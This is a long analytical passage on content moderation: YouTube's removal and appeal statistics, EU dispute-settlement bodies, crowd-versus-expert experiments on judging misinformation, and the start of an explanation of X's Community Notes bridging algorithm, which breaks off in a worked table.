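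### The spring of 2020

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the totals for removals, appeals and reinstatements. The percentages follow from them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstatements | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
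| Reinstatement rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals and appeals both nearly doubled, but reinstatements almost quadrupled. If YouTube would otherwise have repeated the first quarter's 166,000 appeals and 41,000 reinstatements, the change added 159,000 appeals and 120,000 reinstatements, which means about three in four of the additional appeals succeeded.

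YouTube also said that its reviewers normally clear millions of videos flagged by software each quarter, far more than the 161,000 it reinstated. The software did not have to remove every video it flagged that spring, so the number of wrongful removals may have been lower than the number of videos reviewers would have cleared. But if reviewers would have cleared two million videos and the software removed half of them, one million removals were wrong and appeals corrected only about one in six.

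The company deliberately accepted the most errors in child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. Some of the removed videos were innocent dares and challenges that the software had classified as dangerous to children.

The figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube also lowered its software's thresholds to "cast a wider net". The first quarter also included the first weeks of the closures. People in lockdown may have uploaded different videos, and Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides an Overview of Video and Comment Removals* (2020) linked the many child-safety removals partly to rule changes that followed a US settlement over children's data.

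YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals and stopped giving strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident they broke the rules. Uploaders who faced no strike had less reason to appeal, so wrongful removals may have increased by more than reinstatements did.

Even so, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a jump from 25% to 50%. Tubefilter had earlier reported a rate of 22%, on 109,000 appeals, for the last quarter of 2019. YouTube later revised how it counted appeals and reinstatements for that quarter, but did so before publishing the spring figures.

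Facebook also sent many moderators home, with the opposite result. Its removals of content involving child sexual abuse fell by almost half, and removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. Users probably did not suddenly post that much less of this material. YouTube's absent reviewers would have cleared innocent videos, while Facebook's would have confirmed violations that the software could not settle alone. Reviewers prevent both wrongful removals and missed violations, and a platform that loses them has to accept more of one or the other.

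When YouTube published its figures, reviewers were starting to return, and the company was assigning them where they would make the most difference.

### Why appeals can't give the error rate

Matt Koval, then YouTube's liaison to creators, had defended the earlier 22% rate by saying that a very high rate would suggest many mistaken removals, while a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes. The rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a low one can come from accurate software or from reviewers who reject every appeal.

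Over 97% of uploaders who lost a video in the spring of 2020 did not appeal. If all of those unappealed removals were correct, YouTube wrongly removed 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of the videos it took down. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly removed about 5.6 million. The actual number is probably between these figures, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, but the data cannot narrow the range.

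The reinstatement rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, 100 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wronged uploaders appeals, which makes ten appeals, and one in a hundred of the 900 who broke the rules appeals, which makes nine more. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the reinstatement rate is 53%. If the platform then makes appealing easier, and three in a hundred of the rule-breakers appeal while the wronged uploaders still make ten appeals, the rate falls to 27% even though the software is no less accurate.

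Something similar may have happened at YouTube. In March 2025 Google's *Appeals* showed 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements for a quarter with 9,456,987 removals. The share of appeals that led to reinstatement was 15%, down from 25% in early 2020, mostly because uploaders made more appeals that failed. They appealed 5.1% of removals, up from 2.7%, while the share of all removals that YouTube reversed rose slightly, from 0.7% to 0.8%.

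These ratios are approximate. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so an appeal or reinstatement may concern a video that YouTube removed in the previous quarter. Reporting errors can also affect the ratios. YouTube corrected its reinstatement count for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 because of a bug.

Google says that each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. That reviewer may catch a careless mistake but still applies YouTube's reading of its own rules. YouTube could better estimate how often it wrongly removes videos by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of removed videos, including those whose uploaders never appealed.

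### Who finds the violations

YouTube removed 11.15 million individual videos between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026). Users were the first to detect 123,855 of them, organisations 30,400, and a government agency one. Software detected the rest, nearly 99%. In the spring of 2020, its share was 95%, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*.

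These numbers show who first detected a video, not who decided to remove it. They also understate what users could find. In the quarter that Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* displayed in March 2025, software first detected 96.5% of the removed videos and users 2.8%. But 54.9% of the videos had no views when YouTube removed them, so no viewer had a chance to flag them. Among the 4.3 million that somebody had watched, users first detected about 6%.

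Even a video with one or two views has had little chance of being reported by users. Users detected at most 14% of the removed videos that had more than ten views. That figure assumes that every video they detected had more than ten views, and some must have had fewer. Users might also have flagged many of the others if the software had been slower, so early removal, though good for viewers, makes user reporting look unnecessary.

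About 120,000 of the removed videos had more than 10,000 views. It would be useful to know how often someone had flagged these videos before YouTube acted, and how long the flags had waited, but the published tables don't connect views with the source of detection.

The count of first detections also leaves out most removed videos, because it covers only those YouTube removes individually. When YouTube closes a channel, it takes down every video on it. In the spring of 2026 this removed 86.68 million videos, nearly eight times as many as YouTube removed individually. A user's report of one spam video may lead YouTube to close the whole channel, but the count would not include that report.

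Users report spam most often. They submitted about 90 million flags in one quarter, according to later Google figures that were online in September 2025. Nearly a third of the flags gave spam or misleading content as the reason, and a fifth gave hateful or abusive content. Comparing these flags with the removals above would not show how accurate they were, because the two figures cover different quarters. As in 2017, duplicate flags and uncounted age restrictions would also make users look less accurate than they are. YouTube could report flag accuracy directly by publishing the share of user-flagged videos that broke its rules.

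### What outside dispute bodies find

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, including 5,194 about Facebook and 488 about YouTube. The Centre assesses whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

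The Centre ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions (72%) because the platform had not supplied the content. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Counting the defaults as errors would raise that figure to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to cooperate, not that its original decision was wrong.

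| Platform | Reversals where the platform had removed content | Reversals where it had left content up |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| YouTube | No figure | 121 of 227 (53%) |

These figures exclude defaults. YouTube's 53% covers only content left up that may have broken the rules, because the Centre can open a link to a public video but cannot examine a removed one unless YouTube sends it. At first YouTube sent nothing. A YouTube spokesperson said in an AFP report that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first content, though it still maintains that the Act does not cover comments.

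The Centre sees only cases that somebody thinks are worth pursuing. Three campaign groups filed nearly half of the disputes it examined over content that platforms had left up, and it sided with them 68% of the time. It sided with digiQ, a Slovak group that reports hate speech, 84% of the time. The subject of the complaint matters as much. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 31% of those to leave up alleged misinformation. If next year's complainants send more misinformation cases, the overall reversal rate could fall without any change in moderation.

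Appeals also depend on users' persistence. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested five platforms with 301 reports of illegal content, 134 internal complaints and 50 proceedings before outside bodies. Few ordinary users have the time to take a single post through all three stages.

Other bodies have even higher reversal rates. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights. In cases where the platform had restricted content and was expected to supply that content, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. Comparing its 72.1% with the Appeals Centre's 59%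 would mean little because the two bodies see different cases.

Users can file a dispute for free, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) object in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards dispute bodies for the number of cases they handle. The original proposal drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who found that outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. In their version, the ruling was binding, and the complainant paid a fee that the platform refunded only if the complaint succeeded.

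Such a fee discourages weak cases most. With a €10 fee, someone with a 60% chance of winning expects to lose €4 in fees, so the case is worth bringing if success is worth more than about €7 to them. For someone with a 10% chance, the expected loss is €9, and success must be worth more than €90. The final law allows a small fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges loses business to those that don't. Hungary's body, which charged about €10, dropped its fee in March 2026.

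The incentive Sullivan and colleagues describe is real, though they wrote from experience with a platform industry association, and platforms would save money if fewer people complained. Nobody knows how many of the new cases are weak. A fee would also deter some people who have good cases but little money.

The rulings are not binding either. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. The Appeals Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes and knew of only a handful that they had carried out. A platform that ignores the ruling can also ignore the request for content, since losing by default has few consequences beyond the fee. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared for the European Commission and published in November 2026,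 concluded that the system was working but depended on better cooperation. It listed exchanging information and carrying out decisions among five problem areas.

Thomas Hughes, the Appeals Centre's chief executive, argues that non-binding rulings still expose recurring mistakes (Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). This is currently their best use. A platform that repeatedly loses disputes over Slovak hate speech can learn from them where its filters fail, but not how much hate speech the filters miss.

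### What the Act's trusted flaggers add

The Act also requires platforms to prioritize notices from officially appointed trusted flaggers. These flaggers have added little at YouTube so far. According to Google, they sent 22 notices in the first half of 2025, of which ten concerned hate or harassment and six concerned copyright. Most notices from everyone else concerned copyright.

Priority may make little difference for a typical notice, because YouTube's median response time for all legal notices was under a day, and software handled 221,631 of them, about 30%, without human involvement. A trusted flagger's expertise should matter more in difficult cases where a person has to understand the context, such as a threat in coded language. Expert groups can also still report through YouTube's own Priority Flagger programme, so the low count doesn't mean they have stopped reporting.

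### Channels that disappear overnight

YouTube publishes appeal figures for individual videos, but creators have lately complained most about losing whole channels. The company terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. Each channel gets one appeal, and YouTube did not say how many terminations it had reversed.

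In November 2025 several creators reported that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes, and doubted that anyone had read them. On 8 November YouTube's support account told one creator, who had been waiting since 1 October, that staff review appeals manually, so a response can take time (PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*).

Both experiences could fit the company's statement. A reviewer can recognise an obvious spam channel in a minute, and long waits are to be expected when staff are overloaded. But nobody can watch much of a channel with thousands of videos in a few minutes, so a reviewer who rejected such an appeal that quickly must have relied on a small sample or on the software's report of the violation. The term "manual review" would then be accurate, but the review would not be much of a check. YouTube could settle most of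 the argument by publishing how many terminated channels appeal, how long a reviewer spends on each appeal and how many channels are reinstated.

SplashPlate, a creator whose channel was restored, said that similar errors were ending hundreds of channels a day. YouTube was closing about 33,000 channels a day, so 300 mistakes would be an error rate of about 1%. That is quite possible, but SplashPlate had no way to count the mistakes. Most terminations are for spam, and many of those channels' owners don't intend to appeal. The overall error rate could therefore be low even if mistakes are frequent among established creators, who may also lose their income when a channel is terminated.

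In October 2026, the creator xj0nathan said that YouTube had deleted his channel, which had 190,000 subscribers and more than 3,000 videos, after he uploaded footage of a horror game with the nudity covered by black boxes. He said he had received no earlier strikes and that YouTube rejected his appeals within minutes. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did a YouTuber lose their channel after a Hellraiser gameplay upload?* gives only his side. YouTube's rules allow immediate termination for severe violations, so the lack of strikes does not by itself show a mistake.

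YouTube began to soften its channel terminations in October 2025 with a pilot that lets some creators request a new channel a year after losing the old one, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. A year without income is a severe penalty if the termination was wrong, and a new channel doesn't correct the original decision.

By June 2026, YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a campaign against low-quality AI video, and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify such videos, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Like Facebook's trust survey, these surveys would be harder to manipulate than the report button if YouTube chooses whom to ask. But creators who never show their faces complained that the campaign was hurting them too, and viewers could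 make the same mistake as the software if both treat a missing presenter as a sign of AI.

YouTube's newest test gives some channels a warning before termination. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, reports that creators facing termination under certain spam rules get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete their whole library and keep their subscribers. The test would not have helped xj0nathan, whom YouTube accused of posting sexual content rather than spam. It could also keep errors out of the statistics, because a creator who isn't sure which videos are at fault may delete hundreds that broke no rules to save the channel. YouTube would not have removed those videos itself, so the creator would have no decision to appeal.

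## Experiments: can a crowd judge well, and will it judge honestly?

Enforcement figures depend on which items people choose to report or appeal, and usually on the company's own view of who was right. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving the same items to laypeople and to professionals who don't work for the platform. In most of their experiments, participants judge whether a news story is true, so the results are more relevant to Facebook's reviewer pilot or Community Notes than to YouTube's flags. Someone who can spot a false headline may still misjudge whether footage of a street battle breaks a rule on violence.

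### Headline readers against fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used articles from Facebook, whose selection software favoured those that concerned civic life or health, looked false, or had spread widely. The researchers started with 796 links, removed dead links and articles with no factual claim at the top, and drew 207 at random from the rest.

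Three experienced fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its main claim online. The laypeople were 1,128 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's web address. They spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each article. Both groups scored the articles on seven scales, including accuracy, reliability and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged these into one rating.

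There was no set of correct answers, so Allen and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The researchers then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average. Crowds of eight laypeople who saw the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62, and crowds of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. Crowds of twelve who did not see the publisher's name reached 0.57.

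The crowd seems to match or beat the professionals because the comparison favours it. The researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out. If fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with each other, a fourth of the same kind would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the first three. By the same arithmetic, the crowd of 22 would correlate at about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. So the crowd did slightly worse than one professional, which is still impressive for people who had read only two sentences.

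The benchmark also depends on which professionals the researchers hired. Correlations between pairs of the three fact-checkers ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so two agreed closely and the third often differed from both. In a second panel, made up of four journalists, the average correlation was 0.67.

A platform that wants to label articles needs a verdict as well as a rating. Allen and colleagues therefore tested how well the crowd's ratings separated articles that most fact-checkers called true from all the others. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A crowd of 26 people who saw the publisher scored 0.86.

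A platform has to choose one cutoff for all articles, so that result doesn't mean the crowd was right about 86% of them. With a cutoff chosen on one set of articles and tested on another, the crowd agreed with the professionals on 74% of the articles that divided the fact-checkers and 83% of those on which they were unanimous. The AUC was also higher for the 102 unanimous articles (at least 0.90) than for the other 105 (at most 0.78).

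A crowd is thus weakest on the articles for which a platform would most like a second opinion. But the answer counted as correct on those articles was often decided by a two-to-one vote among the fact-checkers, so some of the crowd's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers equally well on political and other articles, even though the fact-checkers agreed less with one another about political articles (0.56) than about others (0.69).

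Raters agreed more with the fact-checkers if they knew more about politics, did better on a test of analytical thinking, or were Democrats. But restricting a crowd of 26 to the better half on any of these measures didn't significantly improve its judgments, because averaging had already removed much of the noise. Choosing better raters mainly saved money, since about half as many could agree with the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

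Ten laypeople's ratings of an article cost roughly $0.90. Nieman Lab's *Crowds of regular people are as good at moderating fake news* (2020) cites a report that Facebook's six US fact-checking partners, with 26 full-time staff, checked about 200 items a month. Ten laypeople could have rated each of those items for about $180 a month. But the platform would get only a score, without the evidence and explanation that a fact-checker provides.

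The researchers worked with Facebook's Community Review team, and one of them, David Rand, had advised the company on its reviewer pilot. They could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles and acknowledge that it could have picked easy ones. They also analysed headlines that academics had selected, and the crowd did substantially better on those, so it is unlikely that Facebook's articles were unusually easy. The raters' average age was 35 and two-thirds had a degree, so they were not typical Americans.

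### A harder test with fresh news

A platform gains most from catching a false story in its first days, when it spreads fastest and no fact-checker has published a verdict. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested crowds under these conditions. Laypeople and professional fact-checkers evaluated 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, with laypeople contributing 12,883 evaluations.

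*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), by members of the team, compares crowds with professional fact-checkers. About 90 Americans read each story in full, and the stories came from low-quality publishers on the left, on the right and without a clear leaning. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. The crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers reached at most 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

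The team gives three likely reasons its crowds did worse than those of Allen and colleagues. Facebook's set included mainstream publishers, and laypeople are better at judging mainstream news. Many of its articles were months or years old, so the facts were settled and some raters may already have known them. People can also judge a whole article differently from its headline, perhaps because the full text makes a false story more persuasive.

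Recognising publishers can explain only part of the difference. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, raters who didn't see the publisher still had an AUC of 0.83, although mainstream headlines may sound different. Neither experiment varied the age of the articles, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

Larger crowds should approach perfect accuracy if every reader is a little better than chance and makes independent errors, but Godel and colleagues' crowds did not. Their results fit Dietrich and List's model of jurors who all see the same misleading evidence, since the writer of a false story tries to mislead all its readers in the same way. The professionals' 72.8% means that even trained people with internet access often disagree about a new story, so a platform has no perfect answer against which to train its software or score its volunteers.

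### Searching for evidence

A crowd could reduce its shared errors by considering evidence beyond the article. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had liberal and conservative raters judge 374 articles in three ways. Some raters only viewed the article. Others also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group reviewed the links the searchers had collected instead of searching themselves.

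Both kinds of research reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Raters who searched for themselves agreed most closely with professional journalists, and a panel of at least 16 such raters predicted a journalist's rating better than another journalist did. This comparison is fairer than the one between 0.66 and 0.62, because it measures the panel and the other journalist against the same person's rating. Facebook helped fund the study, and Resnick had advised the company on its reviewer pilot.

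Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that following the same advice can make misinformation more believable. In five experiments, they asked Americans to judge popular articles with and without searching online, and took the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the truth. The table gives the effect of searching in percentage points.

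| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The articles from experiment 2, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about Covid-19, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
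| 5. New articles, separate groups, Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching generally made people more likely to believe an article they had read, whether or not it was true. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose somewhat more than belief in false ones, while in the other three it rose less. Searching therefore didn't consistently help people tell true from false. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to "false".

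This seems to happen because of what search engines return. Reliable outlets often ignore a false story, so the sites that repeat it fill the results, which researchers call a data void. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Searchers became more likely to believe a false article if at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable sites, but not if all their results came from very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so other differences between the searchers may have contributed.

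The choice of search words mattered. People who pasted in the false article's headline or web address got at least one unreliable result 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that used that whole phrase, 63% returned unreliable sites, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did.

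These findings are compatible with those of Resnick and colleagues, who measured the judgment of panels and required a link as evidence. A panel can still give the right answer if only a few members end up in a data void. Facebook's community reviewers had to look for sources that supported or contradicted a claim, so a hoax copied by several minor sites could have looked well corroborated. A platform could reduce this risk by telling reviewers to search in their own words and by leaving known unreliable sites out of the results.

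Search has also changed since Aslett and colleagues recorded those results in 2021. Google now often shows an AI-written summary above the results. A correct summary could steer reviewers away from a data void, but a wrong one will lead many reviewers to make the same mistake.

### When raters know their answers count

Raters who know that their answers affect what others see may have a reason to lie. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this with 984 Americans in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* They asked whether people recognised a news site and how much they trusted it, much the same two questions as in Facebook's trust survey. Each person rated ten mainstream sites, ten highly partisan ones and ten that mostly published false stories, drawn from a list of 89.

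The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook to help more users see content from trusted sites. This gave participants an opportunity to influence what Facebook showed by overstating their trust in outlets on their own side.

Some apparently did, because the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the same site widened slightly with the announcement. The change was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The crowd still recognised poor sources about as well as before. On the 60 sites that professional fact-checkers had also rated, the correlation between the crowd's ratings and the fact-checkers' was 0.87 without the announcement and 0.88 with it.

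The crowd stayed accurate because the researchers gave the two parties equal weight and both exaggerated by similar amounts. Suppose members of each party rate their own side's outlets 0.3 points too high and the other side's 0.3 points too low. These errors cancel out in an evenly split panel, but if 80% of the panel belongs to one party, that party's outlets gain 0.18 points and the other party's outlets lose as much. A platform would have to balance its panel or weight the answers, which is harder in countries with many parties or one dominant group.

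Participants also had little incentive to answer dishonestly. Each was one of hundreds, and an academic survey was unlikely to change anyone's feed. The owner of a false-news site, or a campaign in the week before an election, would have far more to gain from skewing a platform's ratings. The best protection against them is to choose raters at random. If attackers make up 1% of eligible users and a platform draws eight raters, the chance that they form a majority is less than one in 100 million.

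### The penalty for being unknown

Pennycook and Rand's earlier version of this test, published in 2019, also found that laypeople's trust in publishers closely matched fact-checkers' ratings. In both experiments, people overwhelmingly distrusted sites they had never heard of, and in the 2020 experiment they recognised only about 30% of the sites. Ranking sites by trust would therefore demote new hoax sites, but it would also unfairly demote a careful new local newspaper.

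Facebook avoided this penalty by ignoring respondents who didn't know an outlet. Epstein and colleagues advise against this, because people who believe false news are much more likely to visit false-news sites and so to recognise them. The researchers suggest showing raters sample articles first, or asking them to judge individual articles without the publisher's name and then averaging the ratings for each site.

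The second option would combine the strengths of both kinds of rating. A new outlet could earn a good score from its articles, and the platform could apply that score to the outlet's next story at once. This would require many more ratings, but at about $0.09 each, having ten people rate each of 20 articles would cost only $18 per outlet.

### Volunteers who choose their own targets

In all the experiments so far, the researchers decided what people would judge, whereas flaggers and Community Notes contributors choose for themselves. The theory of costly participation predicts that those who take part will hold strong views. *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this self-selection makes their reports worse.

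They argue that wanting to be accurate and wanting to hurt the other side are separate motives that can add up. Suppose someone reports a post only when her reasons add up to at least three points. A falsehood is worth two points to her and an opponent's post is worth one, so she reports only false posts by opponents. Someone who gives falsehoods the same two points but has no interest in politics reports nothing. A fanatic who gives an opponent's post three points reports every one, true or false. Moderate partisanship can therefore increase the number of accurate reports, but extreme partisanship can make reports unreliable.

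To find out which case is typical, the researchers showed 2,380 Americans a feed of 80 headlines: 30 false, 30 true and 20 about entertainment. Participants could scroll past a headline or flag it as false, but they had to explain each flag in writing. Although the survey was paid, 30.7% flagged nothing. The researchers scored participants' political motivation from their political knowledge, their dislike of the other party and how extreme their views were, then split them at the median. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the number of flags and the number of headlines shown.

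| | Less politically motivated half | More politically motivated half |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 5,305 | 10,259 |
| Flag accuracy | 61.5% | 77% |
| Share of false headlines flagged | 9% | 22% |
| Share of true and entertainment headlines flagged | 3% | 4% |

The more political half of participants flagged false headlines more than twice as often as the other half, but true ones hardly more often. They were biased towards flagging headlines that favoured the other party, but most of their additional flags were correct. The researchers also analysed dislike of the other party and extreme views separately, and people who scored higher on either flagged more, with more bias and better accuracy. This suggests that the result isn't only due to well-informed people finding false stories easier to spot.

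The accuracy figures would not carry over to a real feed, where false posts are much rarer than three in eight. If only 1% of posts were false and people flagged at the same rates, about 5% of the more political group's flags and about 3% of the other group's would be correct.

Real volunteers did far better than that. Martel and colleagues also analysed the first six months of Birdwatch, the 2021 pilot of Community Notes on Twitter (now X). Professional fact-checkers assessed 461 tweets that volunteers had called misleading and agreed with 79.4% of the notes on them. In an earlier, smaller Birdwatch study by Allen, Martel and Rand, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of 57 cases, according to MIT Sloan. Volunteers probably flagged only tweets they felt sure about, since they had to defend each choice in writing. The larger sample also gave extra weight to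 tweets with three or more notes, which may have been easier cases.

The volunteers mostly wrote notes on their political opponents' tweets. Among notes whose writers' politics the researchers could infer, 67% concerned misleading tweets from the other side, 16% concerned accurate tweets from the other side, and only 12% concerned misleading tweets from the writer's own side. About four in five notes against opponents were therefore correct. But if most volunteers lean one way, their flags can be highly accurate while one side's false posts go largely unchecked. In the earlier study, volunteers also tended to rate fact-checks as more helpful when the writer shared their politics.

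More extreme users wrote more notes, as the theory predicts. They were not significantly more or less accurate than moderates, so the platform showed neither the gain in accuracy seen in the survey nor the feared loss. Nearly three-quarters of the people admitted to the pilot never wrote a note. Excluding strong partisans would have removed a large share of an already small supply of notes.

Twitter had selected these volunteers from applicants and tried to balance their views, so the results provide little evidence about organised attacks. A platform that assigns the items, as Facebook did in its reviewer pilot, can cover both sides and keep campaigners out, but its reviewers never see posts that the software missed.

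### Whom users accept as judge

A crowd can be accurate and still lack public support. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 US Facebook users to rate decisions to remove a post or leave it up. They attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. They had picked both the outcome and the supposed judge at random, so differences in the judges' scores could not come from better decisions. Participants scored their satisfaction, their trust in the judge and whether Facebook should keep using it, among other things, on a scale spanning 20 points.

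Experts scored highest, 1.7 points above juries and 1.8 above algorithms, but their one-point lead over contractors was too small to be conclusive in a sample of this size. The researchers had expected juries to come first because they are independent and democratic. When respondents compared all four, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but about a third called it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly.

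The main objection to juries, raised by 30% of participants, was that members would impose their own views. Individual jurors surely would, but the accuracy experiments suggest that much of this bias cancels out in a balanced panel. A platform might win more support for juries by explaining how it balances them and publishing how often they agree with experts. Participants already seemed open to part of this argument, since 42% said in some form that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals.

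Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the outcome raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. The researchers deliberately chose nine divisive posts, which probably made outcomes matter more than in routine cases. But divisive cases are also where a platform most needs people to accept decisions they dislike.

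The preference for experts may not extend to professional fact-checkers. A 2019 Pew survey cited by Nieman Lab found that 70% of Republicans and 48% of Americans overall thought fact-checkers were biased. In an experiment summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, partisans judged the credibility of fact-checks labeled as the work of human experts, a crowd or AI. Their political bias was weaker when the label credited a crowd or AI, but remained when it credited human experts. Pan and colleagues asked who should have the authority to remove a post, whereas fact-checkers only try to persuade readers. People may want experts to decide what gets removed but find corrections easier to accept from other users.

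## Community Notes: how the scoring works and what studies of X found

Twitter, now X, launched the Birdwatch pilot in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in late 2022. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and the public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

X doesn't remove or label a post because it has a note, and its staff can't edit what the volunteers write. Notes are therefore a check on the software that ranks posts, which can spread a popular falsehood to millions of people. They don't help users whose posts automated moderation wrongly removed.

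Meta modelled its programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in different languages. X publishes its scoring code, the notes and the ratings, so outsiders can study its programme far more closely than YouTube's flags or Facebook's trust scores.

### From ratings to a published note

Birdwatch at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". If nearly all the raters came from one political side, that side could decide which notes were recommended. Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually rate notes differently. Twitter's researchers describe the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022).

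The software counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the user's generosity compared with other raters.
- f_u is the user's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product raises the prediction if the two are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
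- i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the model has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. This is the note's score.

The software receives no information about which party a rater supports. It estimates all these numbers from past ratings, adjusting them step by step to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for μ, i_u and i_n as for f_u and f_n. The model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

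Suppose that μ + i_u is 0.2 for every rater, and that only raters with f_u = +1 have rated a note, all of them "helpful". To match their ratings, i_n + f_n must be about 0.8. Because of the unequal penalties, the best fit gives the note an f_n of about 0.65 and a score of 0.13. If an equal number of raters with f_u = −1 then also rate it "helpful", viewpoint no longer explains the ratings, so the note's f_n falls to zero and its score rises to about 0.7.

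In the 2022 version, X published a note if its score reached 0.40 and marked it "not helpful" if its score was −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between stayed hidden with the status "needs more ratings". The table compares two notes when 80% of raters are at +1 and 20% are at −1, again with μ + i_u = 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (i_n) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Viewpoint (f_n) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
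| Predicted rating from people at +1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Predicted rating from people at −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
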